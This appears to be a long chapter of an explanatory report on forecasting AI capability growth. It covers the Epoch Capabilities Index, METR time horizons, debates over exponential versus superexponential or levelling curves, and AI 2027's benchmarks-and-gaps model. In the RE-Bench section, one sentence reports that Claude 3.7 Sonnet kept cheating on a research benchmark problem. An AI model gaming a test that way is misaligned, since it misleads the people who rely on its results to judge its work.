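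Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through a third model tested on both. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | – | 73% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the old model has a capability of 0 and the middle model a capability of 2. The middle model scored 27 percent on the hard test, which means its capability is one unit below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. The new model's capability is one unit above that, at 4, so it is four units more capable than the old model.

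If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the new model only three units ahead. Determining the right slope requires at least two linking models. If the gap between their logits is twice as large on the hard test as on the easy one, the hard test's slope is twice the easy test's.

Real links are often weaker than this. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-70B scored 70 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-5 scored 91 percent on a much harder mock competition. GPT-4o mini took both tests, scoring 91 percent on the first and 7 percent on the second. Those results are near the top of one scale and the bottom of the other, where scores are least informative about capability. The index therefore relies on many links at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and left out models with fewer than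 four scores. A standard least-squares program then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores.

### Fixing the scale

Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper gives WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are at 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points.

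The index's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one at 130. Epoch also refits the whole index as new scores arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. o3 scored about 144 in an early version of the index and 147 in the 2026 version.

### How well one number fits

On average, the formula explained 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. The trend also held when the researchers dropped benchmarks at random. They did this 100 times, and in 95 percent of cases the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

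The prediction errors differ by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did the reverse. The paper cites an analysis in which Greg Burnham of Epoch found that two components explain most of the variation in scores. One is close to the index. The other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity alongside the general one.

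Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable because nearly all models score close to zero on them. According to the paper, this probably makes the benchmarks look harder than they are.

### Forecasts and recent values

The capability of models that were the best at release rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that line from GPT-5 gave about 4.4 units by October 2028. The paper describes the increase as three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper also tests the method from September 2024, a deliberately unfavourable date when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before answering) were just coming out. A line drawn then would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year.

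If computing budgets stopped growing, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year by the central estimate, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

These are some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's table, which includes releases up to August 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
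| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | None (fixed by definition) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. The paper's forecast has held up so far. Its rate is equivalent to about 13 points a year, which would have added 11 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, and the actual gain was 12.5. But the interval for Claude Fable 5 is twice as wide as the one for o3 and covers more than five months of progress, probably because fewer benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the top models, so combining tests delays saturation but doesn't prevent it.

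Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch's index, which it introduced with its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version uses the same statistical method but adds internal benchmarks to the public ones. Epoch takes its data from its own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' published scores. The internal benchmarks may help Anthropic distinguish between its strongest models, but outsiders can't rerun the calculation without them. Scores from the two versions can't be compared directly unless both fix the same two models at the same values.

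### Converting the index into time horizons

METR hasn't measured every model, and many more models have an ECI value. Forecasters can estimate a missing horizon from the index, for example to compare it with company data on real work. The paper fitted this conversion to a random 60 percent of the models METR had measured:

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where

- h is the 50% time horizon in minutes;
- C is capability on the paper's scale.

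The conversion accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's measured horizons (an R² of 0.85), compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. The formula gives 108 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, which METR measured at 110, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, which METR first estimated at 137.

When Epoch launched the index, its rule of thumb was that five points on the public scale correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. METR had no figure for GPT-5.5 in May 2026, but this rule implies a horizon of about 12 hours. GPT-5.5's ECI of 158.7 is 8.7 points above GPT-5's, which corresponds to 1.7 doublings of GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1.

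However, the rule comes from METR's original tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 ECI points apart, which corresponds to 4.7 doublings on the original suite and 5.9 on the newer one, Time Horizon 1.1. The newer suite therefore implies about four points per doubling, which raises the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 16 hours.

The conversion assumes that the new model has the same mix of strengths as the older ones. It gives Claude Opus 4.6, which has an ECI of 155, a horizon of 7 or 8 hours, but METR's estimate was about 12. METR's interval includes both figures. Still, the conversion would be expected to give too low a horizon if Claude models are better at software than is typical for their ECI, because most of METR's tasks involve software.

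It also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, and this assumption matters more for forecasts. The paper converts its forecast of 4.4 units for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, but its printed formula gives about 48 forty-hour weeks. The difference is one and a half doublings, or roughly half a year of progress. Both figures are hundreds of times longer than any horizon used to fit the line.

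### Lewis's objection

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither the index nor anything else measures AI capability in equal steps. On a thermometer, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. Without such a scale for capability, we can say that one model is better than another but not by how much, so we can't say whether progress is speeding up.

According to Lewis, the problem is that test scores measure ability indirectly. A score reflects skill at answering the test's questions, and that skill reflects the ability people care about. Even if both relationships are loose, scores can still be used to rank people. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but the scores don't show that the first person is 50 percent better.

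The logistic curve determines how much capability a given rise in score represents on the ECI. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 88 to 95 percent. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the first rise would count for more than three times as much as the second. In the paper's test, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did. Lewis concedes that the choice between them makes little difference to the overall picture.

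A more serious worry is that people design benchmarks to separate current models. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became more sensitive to small differences, scores could keep rising at the same pace. Distinguishing this from steady progress with the statistical method requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and suspects that this contributed to the acceleration Epoch AI found in April 2024. Lewis considers the evidence far from conclusive, because the method may have properly corrected for the steeper slopes.

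The index also doesn't match common impressions of progress. On the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found the earlier step more impressive. The paper suggests that sparse data on older models may explain the mismatch. Lewis replies that the index was never guaranteed to track how impressive models seem.

Time horizons give a very different picture of the same models:

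| Step | Time between releases | ECI points gained | Horizon gained | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 months | 15.6 | 1 hour | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 5 months | 8.2 | 2.6 hours | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 5.0 | 8.4 hours | 1.7 |

Between the second step and the third, progress slowed when measured in ECI points, more than tripled when measured in hours, and barely changed when measured in doublings. The slowdown in points could be measurement error, but the increase in hours is far too large for that.

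Lewis thinks hours can't be the right unit of capability either. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis also suggests that the trend may be exponential because the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. Steady gains in an AI's ability would then produce exponential growth in its horizon. Research on how long people take to answer test questions is consistent with this explanation.

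### Do forecasts need equal steps?

One reply is that an hour of human work has a meaning independent of the test. Lewis accepts part of this, since time has a true zero and eight hours is twice four. "The horizon doubled in 3.6 months" is therefore a claim that new measurements can contradict. This is enough for a milestone that is itself defined by time, such as completing month-long software projects, provided the task lengths are accurate.

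A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, or twice as useful. Lewis considers usefulness the more plausible reading because employers pay for labour by the hour. But as horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers' productivity found effects between −20 and +20 percent. Lewis concludes that economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, and otherwise prefers evidence about specific questions, such as counts of security incidents.

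A second reply is that a forecast needs only a stable relation between the index and the milestone. If AI can do a programmer's whole job once the index reaches some level, stretching or squeezing the scale moves the trend and the level together, so the trend still reaches that level on the same date. This is correct, so Lewis's argument doesn't make forecasting impossible.

Extending the trend still requires choosing a scale. If the index stands at 150, gains 14 points a year and has to reach 192, a straight line gets there in three years. If the same figures are converted to hours at five points per doubling, and the last year's gain in hours repeats every year, getting there takes almost 400 years. Past data rule out linear growth in hours, but they can't rule out every milder slowdown. A forecaster needs a scale on which progress has been regular and a reason to think it will stay regular.

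The forecast also assumes that the relation between the index and the milestone will hold. Researchers can check this relation for time horizons, where it has been good enough to estimate a missing value to within a factor of about two, but not for a milestone that no AI has reached. The index also changes as Epoch adds benchmarks, so a score of 192 may not represent the same capability in 2029 as it does now. Lewis does not object to extending a trend to a threshold, but points out that the argument then depends entirely on the choice of threshold. The AI Futures model, for instance, includes 80% horizons from about 3 to 125 years, a range of 5.4 doublings, or about two years of progress at the index's current pace.

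## Is progress exponential, faster than exponential, or about to level off?

METR's time horizons since 2019 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Anyone extending the line has to decide whether it will stay straight, and for a distant milestone this choice can move the forecast date by years.

### Five curves

A measure with no upper limit, such as the time horizon, could follow any of these curves:

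- Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the line stays straight.
- Exponential growth with a change of slope has one doubling time before a certain date and another after it, so the line has a kink.
- Superexponential growth, which features in AI 2027's forecast, has a doubling time that keeps getting shorter, so the line bends upwards.
- Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth. Its simplest formula is H = H₀ / (1 − t/T), where H₀ is the starting value, and it goes to infinity at time T.
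- Logistic growth levels off at a ceiling, so the line flattens.

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today and the milestone is 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is 125 times as long, or just under seven doublings. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon gets there in 28 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24), it gets there in about 21. The total time for n doublings is

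T = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

where

- T is the total time;
- d is the length of the first doubling;
- r is the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before, here 0.9;
- n is the number of doublings.

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and T approaches d/(1 − r), which is 4/0.1, or 40 months. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time remaining before month 40. The first takes 4 of the 40 months, the second takes 3.6 of the remaining 36, and so on. There is always time for another doubling, so on this curve the horizon passes every level within 40 months.

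The simple hyperbola is the case where r is 0.5, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the curve reaches infinity after eight months. But some superexponential curves never reach infinity. If successive doublings took 4, 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 months and so on, they would keep getting shorter, but their total length would grow without limit.

An infinite horizon makes some sense as a description of an AI that succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length that people can do. However, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that frictions in natural systems usually reduce growth rates long before a hyperbola reaches infinity, which turns the curve into an S.

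The table extends the example to the other curves, all starting at 16 hours.

| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reaches 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 4 months | 128 hours | 1,024 | 8,192 | 28 months |
| Doubling every 4 months, then every 8 after the first year | 128 | 362 | 1,024 | 44 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 167 | 6,600 | 61 million | 21 months |
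| Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 115 | 510 | 893 | Never |

After a year, the highest of the four curves is less than one and a half times the lowest. According to METR (2026), the error bars on a single model's horizon have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. A year of data could therefore fit all four.

### What the horizon data can rule out

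For models from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fit better than either a hyperbola or a straight line. This is good evidence against linear growth. It is weaker evidence against superexponential growth, because a simple hyperbola requires each doubling to take half as long as the last, and a trend in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time would be much harder to detect.

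Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried milder alternatives on METR's newer data, which ran up to GPT-5.2. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off all fitted the logarithm of the horizon equally well, but they gave very different forecasts. The straight line's 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033, and the quadratic's was July 2028 to March 2032.

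*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most direct case for levelling off. The paper fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, and finds that growth passed its fastest point on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so a 20-minute miss counts the same for a model with a five-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors count equally. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same data they used to fit it. They acknowledge these problems and present the curve as a plausible alternative to METR's, not as a rigorous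 forecast.

Later models have ruled out this particular curve. A logistic curve rises fastest at half its ceiling. This one rises fastest in mid-2025, when METR measured horizons of around 100 minutes, so its ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is far above that ceiling.

The paper's other model treats the horizon as the product of two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The fitted curves have inflection points in November 2024 for the underlying language model and June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, a new technology takes over as an older one's gains slow, and the horizon's growth can look exponential for years. The paper proves that such a product eventually levels off unless new technologies keep arriving.

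The team's combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Actual horizons exceeded both forecasts before they diverged. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, while doubling every seven months from GPT-5's roughly two hours would have given about six. In November, METR estimated that the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months. So horizons have not plateaued when the model predicted, although they still could later.

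### The acceleration of 2024

The best evidence that the pace has changed comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted them to the earliest results, checked how well they predicted later ones, then added the next result and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. This is a fairer test than asking which curve passes closest to all the points, because a very flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly.

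Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon means exponential growth, so on that measure the fit is still exponential, with a faster rate for reasoning models. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

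WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted it best. Its models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that companies have probably not trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would have been hard to detect. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks without checkable answers.

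An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40 percent, from October 2024. If the April date is right, reasoning models can't fully explain the faster rise in Epoch's index, because OpenAI released its first ones five months later.

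The index has shown no further acceleration since then. On Epoch AI's scores, the record rose 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. METR's doubling times don't show a steady decline either. The estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days in January 2026, and the November figure is about 110 days, although the two estimates use different tasks and have wide intervals. Both trends look more like a single change of slope than a continuous steepening.

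### Did an easy stretch of tasks cause it?

METR's tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. A small improvement could therefore move a model from one end of this range to the other. The best models crossed most of this range between May 2024 and February 2025, when progress seems to have sped up, so the acceleration might come from the choice of tasks.

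Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch by dropping METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Their model instead converts human time into difficulty for AI using a spline, a flexible curve whose only constraint is that difficulty can't fall as tasks get longer. The same curve applies to all 26 AI systems. On all 12 scoring measures, the model predicted success on held-out groups of tasks better than METR's method did. The flat stretch may exist because people spend much of a short task reading instructions, which takes time but adds little difficulty.

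Progress was indeed fastest in the easy range. On METR's current suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and METR (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, which is a doubling every 2.6 months. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes in November 2025, each doubling took 3.7 months. Growth slowed somewhat after models left the easy range, but it was still nearly twice as fast as the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. It should have fallen back to that rate if the easy range had caused the whole acceleration.

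The spline study also includes a more direct check, which estimates each system's ability from which tasks it solves, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's method fits one straight relationship across tasks of all lengths, which smooths over the flat part, so the published horizons behave more like a measure of ability than like true horizons. Ability growth also sped up, so the acceleration is probably real. Growth in the Epoch index, which doesn't use human times, sped up in the same year.

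Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect the relationship between task length and difficulty to stay the same for tasks longer than those in the suite. If 50-hour and 500-hour tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, the horizon will appear to jump when models reach them. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, progress will appear to stall.

### Why growth might keep speeding up

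One argument for faster-than-exponential progress is that longer tasks don't require new skills. On this argument, which Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an AI that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks that take several weeks should also be able to do tasks that take several months. Each doubling of the horizon would then be easier than the last.

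In a simple model where an AI has a constant chance of failing in each hour of human work, its 50% horizon is about ln 2, or 0.69, divided by that chance. A failure rate of 1 percent an hour gives a horizon of 69 hours, and half a percent gives 138. The horizon therefore grows exponentially if the failure rate falls by the same percentage every year. For faster growth, the failure rate has to fall by a larger percentage each year, or the AI has to start catching its own mistakes, so that a mistake in hour 10 no longer ruins the work in hour 100. With good enough error correction, the length of a task would no longer affect the AI's chance of completing it.

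A reader of Todd's article objected that people don't work this way. A junior programmer who can finish a project of a few weeks alone is not necessarily ready to plan and lead one that takes years, because long projects seem to need judgment about architecture and priorities that short ones don't. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that length will soon stop mattering, but a weaker one to the milder claim that each doubling gets a little easier, since a junior programmer who can already handle month-long projects presumably has less to learn than one who can't.

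The other argument is that AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI, which will speed up research again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how this loop could develop. While people do all the research, growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of it, each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last, and growth becomes superexponential. At some point, new generations can't arrive any faster, and growth becomes exponential again, but at the pace of machine research. Finally, capability nears a limit and the curve levels off. If this is right, the candidate curves describe different periods, and a curve that fits one period may not fit the next.

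Research also needs computing power, which weakens the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research. In spring 2026 Todd accepted an estimate that AI was making researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. That effect is too small to explain the result for Mythos, which seemed to bring six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the index. Todd thought the result was more likely a fluke or due to an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not repeat every few months.

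### Why growth might slow down

The acceleration since 2024 coincided with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This could be a one-off gain. Suppose a company initially uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning. It can raise that amount tenfold, to 10 percent, without much more total compute, but it can't keep doing so. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute, and progress may slow towards the old trend.

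Epoch's finding only partly supports this account. A one-off gain should look like a jump followed by a return to the old slope. Reasoning models did bring a jump, but also a steeper slope, which lasted until at least June 2026, 21 months after the first of them came out. That doesn't rule out a later slowdown, since nobody outside the companies knows how much further they can expand reinforcement learning.

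Total compute may also grow more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would do to the horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute too. If training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

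g_H = ε(1 + λ/β) g_C

where

- g_H is the growth rate of the horizon;
- g_C is the growth rate of compute;
- ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same;
- λ/β is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute.

Everything in front of g_C is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. To check that ε is constant, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use much the same algorithms. A single ε of about 0.45 fitted both families reasonably well over four orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute therefore made the horizon almost three times as long. Returns seemed to diminish a little for the largest models.

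They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, an AI with a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. If returns to compute diminish, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

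The model assumes that compute limits research and that AIs doing research can't make up for a shortage of it, which excludes the feedback loop described above. Adding human researchers changes little. If compute growth halves while staff numbers keep rising as before, horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of horizon growth and compute for the rest. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen from the 131 days measured since 2023 to about 285 days. Whitfill and colleagues would expect a much sharper slowdown, because in their model algorithmic progress also stops when compute stops growing.

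The slowdown in compute growth has not happened so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The horizon has grown faster than the model would predict. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate, but METR's November estimate implies that horizons are now growing about tenfold a year. The trend line that gave a one-month horizon in 2029 would have given a one-week horizon in about 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level in 2026. Something besides compute must have contributed. The extra growth may be temporary if it came from reinforcement learning, but it should increase if it came from AI's help with research.

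### What would separate the curves, and how soon

In the example above, the curve with shrinking doubling times takes about 17 months to reach twice the exponential's value. Starting from late 2026, that means spring 2028. Comparing many models could show which curve fits better somewhat sooner, because errors that affect every model alike cancel out. But METR's latest interval for the doubling time is 2.1 to 4.9 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, a four-month doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months after a year, and both values are well inside that interval.

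A slowdown would be easier to see. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, then after only eight months the horizon would be half of what the old trend predicted.

The harder problem is getting tasks long enough to tell the curves apart. Starting from one working week today, a horizon that doubles every four months would reach about 760 hours, or 19 working weeks, in 17 months. METR would then need many tasks of that length and good evidence of how long they take people.

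Other measures can give earlier signs of an acceleration, and in spring 2026 Todd proposed several. One was whether Mythos would reach an 80% horizon of about six hours, but METR's figure was 3.1 hours. Another was whether the next one or two big releases would be above the trend on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, less than a point above a line rising by 14 points a year from GPT-5, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat that score in July. Neither test supports a new acceleration. Todd also suggested watching the price of computing power, which should rise if AI workers become more valuable faster than companies can build chips. The price had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about that much annually.

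The role of compute will be hard to isolate until its growth changes. Whitfill and colleagues used a projection in which compute growth slows around 2028. If horizons keep doubling at the same pace for a year or two after that, better methods or AI's own research must be sustaining the trend. If the doubling time lengthens in proportion to the slowdown, the exponential came mostly from growing compute budgets.

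## How do forecasters get from a benchmark result to an AI that can do the whole job?

Any curve forecasters choose predicts only test results, and real jobs involve bigger projects and vaguer instructions than the tests do. Forecasters can allow for this by estimating when AI will get top marks on a test, then adding time for each thing the test leaves out. Alternatively, they can extend the trend well past the level the job seems to require. AI 2027 published a model of each kind in April 2025.

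### Benchmarks and gaps

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the models, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates. The milestone is a superhuman coder, which means the leading AI company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

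The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck given enough tries and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best model scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. A logistic curve with a ceiling of about 2 reached that score in 2026.

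For the simulation, Lifland and FutureSearch replaced the curve's date with an 80 percent interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic replaced it with one from August 2025 to November 2026. The best actual score at the end of 2025 was 1.13.

The forecasters then estimated how much more progress AI would need. Each row of the table adds a requirement to the ones above it. The figures are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with 80 percent intervals in brackets.

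| What AI must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding projects that take a person about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check the work against | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
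| The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, Jurkovic's to 32.6 and FutureSearch's to 74.6. Most of the gaps have lognormal distributions, so their logarithms follow a bell curve and the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval. A range of 0.8 to 45 months, for example, has a median of 6. These distributions have long upper tails, so the median total is higher than the sum of the medians. The simulation also gives the gaps a correlation of 0.7, on the reasoning that if one turns out to be hard, the others probably will too.

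### A small version with three gaps

The calendar time is shorter than the total because AI speeds up the research that improves it. The model attributes half of the progress in 2024 to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and it lets AI speed up only the algorithmic half. The overall pace is therefore

pace = (m + 1) / 2

where

- pace is the speed of AI progress compared with 2024;
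- m is the speed of algorithmic progress compared with 2024.

As AI crosses the gaps, m rises exponentially to its value for a superhuman coder. Lifland's median for that value was 8.5. Suppose m starts at 1.1 and there are only three gaps: 12 months for longer tasks, 6 for missing feedback and 6 for cost and speed.

| Point reached | Progress needed, at the 2024 pace | m | Pace | Time since saturation |
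| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark saturated | 0 months | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0 months |
| Longer tasks | 12 | 3.06 | 2.03 | 8.5 |
| Missing feedback | 18 | 5.10 | 3.05 | 11.0 |
| Cost and speed | 24 | 8.50 | 4.75 | 12.6 |

AI's help cuts the 24 months almost in half, and the last six months of progress take only 1.6 months. The full model also slows the growth of computing power and research staff from about 2028, then subtracts up to six months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

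Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. Lifland's and FutureSearch's 80 percent intervals ran past 2050. All three also gave overall forecasts that allowed for factors outside the model, and these were later, at 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively.

### How good are the gap estimates?

Adding gaps corrects a bias, because a forecaster who treats saturation as the milestone is in effect setting every gap to zero, which is clearly too low. Even in November 2026, none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met Epoch's standard for an employee.

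Two of the estimates of gap size draw on trends. The estimate for longer tasks uses METR's time horizons, and the one for cost and speed uses the fall in AI prices. If the price of a given capability falls 50-fold a year, a 30-fold drop takes about ten and a half months. AI 2027 acknowledges that the other estimates are much less rigorous.

Lifland's estimate for missing feedback is an example of how forecasters arrive at such a number. On RE-Bench, a model can make several attempts and submit the one that scores best. Lifland guessed that losing this and other feedback would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10, because real tasks are much harder to evaluate, then by 10 to 50 percent, because AI would already have learned most of what it needed from the earlier gaps. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine these ranges, and the result, 0.8 to 45 months, seemed about right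 to him. Treating the ranges as independent lognormals gives 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of about 4 months, compared with 6 for o3-mini's range.

That discrepancy is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. FutureSearch put the same gap at 18 months, partly because AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores about ten times as often as people did, so losing that feedback might hurt them more. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports that the forecasters roughly agreed on the saturation date. They differed mostly in their estimates of the gaps, so the benchmark data did little to bring their forecasts closer together.

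Adding the gaps together also assumes that AI crosses them one after another, but a company can work on handling longer tasks, coping with missing feedback and lowering costs at the same time. If the three gaps in the small example closed fully in parallel, AI would need only the 12 months of progress that the longest gap requires. With the same rise in m, that would take about 6 months instead of 12.6.

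AI 2027 defines its milestones so that each is strictly harder than the last. Each gap then covers only the work that remains once AI has reached the previous milestone, which is why the forecasters allowed just one or two months for parallel projects. Adding the gaps together is therefore logically sound, but the total depends on judging how much of one skill AI will pick up while learning another. A forecaster who underestimates that overlap will put the date too late.

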